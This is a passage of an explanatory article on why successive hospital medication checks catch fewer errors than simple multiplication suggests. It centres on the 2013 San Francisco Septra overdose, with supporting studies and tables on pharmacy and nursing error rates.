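so about one dose in 200 would reach a patient with a filling error. Out of 100,000 doses, technicians would fill 3,600 wrongly, pharmacists would miss 756 of these, and nurses would miss about 500 of the 756.

These figures come from different studies and aren't fully comparable. Cina's team counted harmless errors as well as dangerous ones, while Leape's team left out errors that could not have injured anyone and found only 38 at the dispensing stage. The product also covers only filling errors. If a nurse gives a correctly filled dose to the wrong patient, the earlier checks can't catch the mistake.

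The simple assumption is that the checks are independent, meaning that an error the pharmacist missed is no harder for the nurse to notice than any other error. Suppose instead that nurses catch only 10% of what the pharmacists missed:

3.6% × 21% × 90% ≈ 0.7%

About 680 wrong doses in 100,000 would then reach patients, a third more than before. The 10% is only an illustration, but there are good reasons to expect a later check to catch fewer errors than it would on its own.

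### Why a later check catches less

The first check removes most of the obvious errors. Suppose three equally skilled people check a set of doses one after another, and the doses contain 1,000 errors. Of these, 800 are obvious, and each checker catches 95% of the obvious errors that reach them. The other 200 are subtle, such as a wrong vial that looks almost identical to the right one, and each checker catches only 15% of those that reach them.

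| Checker | Errors still present | Errors caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 790 | 79% |
| Second | 210 | 64 | 30% |
| Third | 146 | 24 | 16% |

The first checker catches 79% of errors, as the pharmacists in Cina's study did. The second checker is equally skilled but catches only 30% of the 210 errors that remain, because 170 of them are subtle. A hospital that tested the second checker separately, on unscreened errors, would measure a catch rate of 79% and greatly overestimate how many errors the second check would catch.

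For two equally skilled checkers who work separately, the general rule is

share that both miss = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate

The variance measures how much errors differ in how hard they are to notice. In this example, the squared average is 4.4% and the variance adds 10.2 percentage points, so the two checkers together miss about 14.6% of errors. If every error were equally hard to notice, the variance would be zero and multiplying the checkers' average miss rates would give the right answer.

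The gap widens with each added check. Five independent checks that each missed 21% of errors would let through about one error in 2,400, while five checks would let through one in 11 with the example's mixture of obvious and subtle errors.

The 2026 trial of double checks suggests that the effect is large in practice. If the first nurse in each pair caught the same share of errors as a nurse working alone, the second caught only about a third of the errors that remained. If the first nurse was less careful because someone else would also check (social loafing), the second caught somewhat more than a third.

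Checks can also fail together because they rely on the same information, such as an incorrect pharmacy label on a drug.

People also check less carefully when they know about other checks. A nurse who knows that a pharmacist approved an order has a good reason to trust it, because most approved orders are correct, but that trust weakens the nurse's own check. Something similar happens when a second checker sees the first checker's answer beforehand (a primed double check) or relies too much on the automated system (automation bias).

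Safety specialists often compare safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where an error reaches the patient when the holes in every slice line up. Multiplying the miss rates of the checks to estimate how often all of them fail assumes that the holes are in random places. In a well-known overdose in San Francisco, the checks failed together mainly because each person relied on somebody else's approval.

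### The overdose in San Francisco

In 2013, a 16-year-old boy came to the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco, for a colonoscopy. He had NEMO deficiency syndrome, a rare genetic disease that causes repeated infections and bowel problems. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) recounts that he should have received one dose of Septra, a common antibiotic, that evening but received 38½.

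Robert Wachter, who headed the medical service at the university's medical centre, interviewed the staff involved and made the case central to his book *The Digital Doctor*. He says in Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015) that the boy took one Septra tablet twice a day long term, and that everybody knew this dose. He counts five or six chances to catch the error.

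The error arose while a doctor in training was correcting the order. According to Salber's (2015) book review, *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, a pharmacist asked her to change the original entry so that the dose would be 160 mg. She typed 160, meaning the total dose, but the software kept the original order's unit, milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and recorded 160 mg for every kilogram.

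The arithmetic after that was correct. One tablet counted as 160 mg, so the number of tablets equalled the boy's weight in kilograms, which must have been about 38.5:

160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.5 tablets

The doctor had the right number in mind and assumed the unit was correct. The order was complete and legible, two of the main benefits of computerized ordering, but neither helped here.

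The software then displayed an alert, and the doctor dismissed it. Wachter told WHYY that physicians get 30,000 to 40,000 medication alerts a month, apparently a total for his hospital (*Diagnosing digital difficulties in medicine*). *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015) reports from a talk by Wachter that the system did not distinguish serious errors from minor inaccuracies.

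The pharmacist who reviewed the order also received an alert and dismissed it. Wachter describes four pharmacists working in a space the size of a motor home, with alerts appearing for every other drug. The pharmacy had asked for 160 mg, and the corrected order contained the number 160. In Seegert's report, the staff saw the number they expected and missed the wrong unit. Mark Graban, who interviewed Wachter for Lean Blog, recalls from the book that the pharmacist also knew the doctor was good and thought the dose might belong to a new protocol.

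The order then went to a $7 million pharmacy robot, which picked the product and quantity ordered and sealed the tablets in barcoded packets. Wachter thinks a technician pouring tablets from a jar would have stopped about halfway and asked the pharmacist what was going on. Nobody can know this, but someone counting out 38 tablets for one dose has plenty of time to wonder why. The hospital had never relied on a technician's surprise as a formal safeguard, so it was easy to lose when the robot took over.

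The nurse did have doubts. She was filling in on an unfamiliar ward, and according to EyeWorld, a magazine for eye surgeons, she had previously given Septra only as a liquid or into a vein. So she had little sense of how many tablets were normal, though she knew 38 was strange. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) adds that she had worked at the hospital for ten months. She thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and wondered whether the boy was in a research programme.

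Wachter says the nurse also didn't want to look foolish and didn't feel she had permission to stop the process. She knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had approved the order, and she expected to learn for certain from the barcode scanner whether the dose was right. When she scanned the first tablet, the computer showed that she still had to give the rest, and this convinced her that the dose was correct.

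The boy could have objected, since he normally took one tablet. Graban recalls that the nurse asked the boy about the dose and he said he didn't know. According to Salber, his mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure, so a cupful may have seemed less odd to him.

He swallowed them all. He later complained of anxiety, mild confusion and tingling so strong that he felt numb all over, which led the staff to discover the error. He then had a major seizure and stopped breathing. He survived after about an extra week in intensive care. The hospital fired nobody and has since changed both the software and its procedures.

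### What the robot and the scanner verified

Some of the checks in San Francisco could have revealed the overdose, and others could not have done so even when they worked perfectly.

| Check | Compared the order or dose with | Able to reveal the overdose? |
|---|---|---|
| Software alert | Rules about the drug | Yes, and an alert appeared |
| Pharmacist's review | Knowledge of the drug and the patient | Yes |
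| Robot | The order | No |
| Nurse's judgment | Her idea of a normal dose | Yes, and she had doubts |
| Barcode scan | The order | No |

The robot and the scanner both compared the tablets with an order that was wrong. In Wachter's words, at this stage "the barcode's job is to defend the order". Both machines had a miss rate of 100% for errors in the order, so in the product formula each miss rate multiplies the number of errors by one. A hospital would be mistaken to count the machines as two more layers of protection against a wrong prescription.

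The scan also weakened the nurse's own check. She had been uncertain and might still have called someone, but the scan looked like new evidence for the dose, even though it only repeated the order. If she had known that the scanner could not check whether a dose was sensible, the result should not have reassured her at all.

Repeating a check adds little when most of the remaining errors are ones it can't detect. Suppose that 100 doses are wrong, 90 because someone picked the wrong product and ten because the order is wrong. A scanner that catches 99% of the wrong products and none of the wrong orders would leave about 11 faulty doses. A second, identical scanner would reduce this to about ten. If a pharmacist instead compared the orders with the patients' usual drugs and caught only half of the wrong ones, about six faulty doses would remain.

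The same problem can arise when staff pass on a wrong dose by hand. CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a woman taking digoxin, a heart drug. Her home medication list gave the dose as 0.0625 without a unit, and staff did not check it when they reconciled her drugs. At a rehabilitation centre, the ordering software did not accept milligrams, so a doctor converted the dose into micrograms. The doctor converted it correctly but started from a dose that was ten times too high, so the order was for 625 micrograms instead of about 62.

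The pharmacist saw a warning that the dose exceeded the daily maximum, but overrode it and did not call the doctor, although the centre's policy required the call. A nurse copied the 625-microgram dose into the administration record and gave the drug. As in San Francisco, the software had flagged the problem, but the order passed through the later steps unchanged.

A second clinician is not necessarily an independent check either. In a malpractice case reported in The Hospitalist, a woman was receiving acetylcysteine, the antidote to paracetamol poisoning, at 16 times the proper rate. Hours after she began having seizures, a doctor who did not know the drug well ordered the same rate again. Two doctors with the same gap in knowledge are likely to accept the same wrong dose, whether or not they talk to each other.

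The best way to strengthen a row of checks is therefore to add information that the earlier ones didn't use. In San Francisco, the boy's usual dose would have been enough to reveal the error, because the new order was 38 times as large. The software could have displayed the two doses side by side or blocked the order. A hard stop would be more useful here than for the Philadelphia trial's drug combination, because hardly any patient could need 38 tablets at once, so it would rarely delay proper treatment.

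Wachter also wants any member of staff to be able to stop the process without fearing the consequences. In San Francisco, this alone might have been enough, because the nurse had already noticed that something was wrong. But it would not have helped if she had been confident in the order, so a block in the software is still necessary.

### How much the checks still stop

The overdose became famous because every check failed, so it is a poor guide to how often a series of checks fails. If the pharmacist had telephoned the doctor, the staff would have corrected the order within minutes and nobody outside the hospital would have heard of it. Even on the pessimistic assumption that nurses catch only 10% of the errors pharmacists miss, the two checks together would stop 81% of filling errors. With the Boston figure for nurses, they would stop 86%.

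Wachter does not want hospitals to go back to paper. He told PSNet that technology is among the top two or three causes of harm and ways of catching errors, and that he would not go to a hospital without computerized ordering or barcoding. He cited a study that attributed 6% of about 100,000 reported medication errors to technology. He thinks this is an underestimate, because many people would not blame the technology if a doctor missed an important alert after 57 others.

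The 6% figure can't show how well the checks work together, because it comes from reports and doesn't measure how many errors each check stopped. A better test would follow the same errors from one check to the next, but few studies have done this.

*Characteristics of medication errors with parenteral cytotoxic drugs* traces 60 reported errors with cancer drugs, mostly given by infusion, from where they began to what happened to the patient.

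| Type of error | Prescribing or transcribing | Pharmacy preparation | Nurse's preparation | Nurse's administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose too high | 18 | 7 | 2 | – |
| Wrong drug | 3 | 13 | 2 | – |
| Wrong patient | – | – | – | 5 |
| Wrong portable pump | – | 4 | – | – |
| Dose too low or not specified | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Other | 3 | – | 1 | – |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 5 | 5 |

All 25 errors that began with the doctor reached the patient, but nurses stopped some of those that began in the pharmacy. That pattern would be expected if the later checks mainly compared the drug with the order. A nurse can notice that a bag contains a different drug from the one prescribed, but if the doctor prescribed too much and the pharmacy prepared that amount, the bag matches the order and the comparison doesn't reveal the error.

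The study probably leaves out wrong prescriptions for cancer drugs that were caught in time, because a pharmacist who corrects an order before preparing the drug may never file a report. It therefore does not show that pharmacists and nurses miss every such error. In some of the cases, staff discovered the error after the first dose of a course and could still correct the later doses. Checking an order again before the next dose can therefore limit the harm even after an earlier check has failed.

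The study behind PSNet's *Automated identification of antibiotic overdoses and adverse drug events* (2018) linked dose alerts to records of the drugs nurses gave. Of 55,546 antibiotic orders, 539 (about 1%) led to a confirmed overdose after someone had overridden a dose alert. These overdoses show, better than a single famous case could, that later checks can also fail after someone overrides an alert. But such records don't separate the pharmacist's check from the nurse's, so we can't tell from them how many errors each let through.

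Neither of the two pharmacy studies that counted errors most directly shows how many of those errors nurses would catch. Cina's observers removed the faulty doses before any nurse could receive them. At the French military hospital, nurses did receive the doses, but nobody counted the errors they missed.
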